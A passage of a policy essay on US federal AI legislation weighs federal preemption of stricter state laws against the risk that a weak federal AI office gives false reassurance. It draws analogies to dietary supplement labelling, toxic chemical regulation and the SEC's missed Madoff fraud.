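A floor removes most of the gap because stricter state laws survive, but it gives industry much less than a ceiling would. Companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law. This is a small burden for frontier developers so far because the three state laws are similar, and they worry more about what the other 47 states might do. Preemption has also been the main thing Republicans and the industry get in return for accepting federal rules. Obernolte has not agreed to the floor, and Lieu, who will join the House Democratic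 leadership in January, says he would reject a ceiling.

The lighter options don't need this bargain, because naming an official, writing CAISI into statute and requiring reports to a federal office would not conflict with any state law. Congress could pass them while it debates the rest, although supporters of stronger rules may want to keep the easy parts in a larger package.

### Would a weak office give false reassurance?

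The best objection to the lighter options comes from people who want more regulation. They argue that people may assume a named office is protecting them when it can do very little.

People can believe that a government agency approves a product when it doesn't. American companies can sell dietary supplements without approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and since 1994 many labels have had to say that the agency has not evaluated their claims. In a 2002 Harris poll, 59% of adults still thought a government agency had to approve supplements before anyone could sell them.

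A weak law can reassure legislators too. In 1976 Congress made the Environmental Protection Agency responsible for toxic chemicals, but let about 62,000 existing ones stay on the market and made it very hard to restrict them. The agency restricted only a handful over the next four decades. A court threw out most of its asbestos ban in 1991, and Congress didn't fix the law until 2016. The weak law let everyone say that chemicals already had a regulator, though nobody knows whether a stronger one would have passed sooner without it.

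An office with strong legal powers can still mislead people if it seems to have checked something it hasn't, so giving it more power is not a reliable fix. The Securities and Exchange Commission had strong powers, yet it examined Bernard Madoff's firm several times and missed his fraud. Its inspector general found in 2009 that Madoff had told potential investors about the examinations, and that this had encouraged more of them to invest. Licensed auditors could do the same damage by certifying a safety framework that nobody knows how to judge.

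A weak federal office is less likely to mislead customers about loss of control than about supplements, because few people choose an AI product on the assumption that the government has tested it for escape. The more likely problem is that Congress would treat the subject as finished. Stricter state laws would help prevent that, because companies subject to them would have a reason to keep asking Congress for a better law. The worst arrangement would be a weak federal office combined with a ban on stricter state laws, because it would replace the states' protection with little more than reassurance.

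Congress can also make the office's limits public. Space companies must tell their passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle. Similarly, a law naming an AI office could forbid companies to present the office's tests as approval. It could also require the office to publish a yearly list of the frontier developers it had not examined and the incidents it had learned about only from the news.
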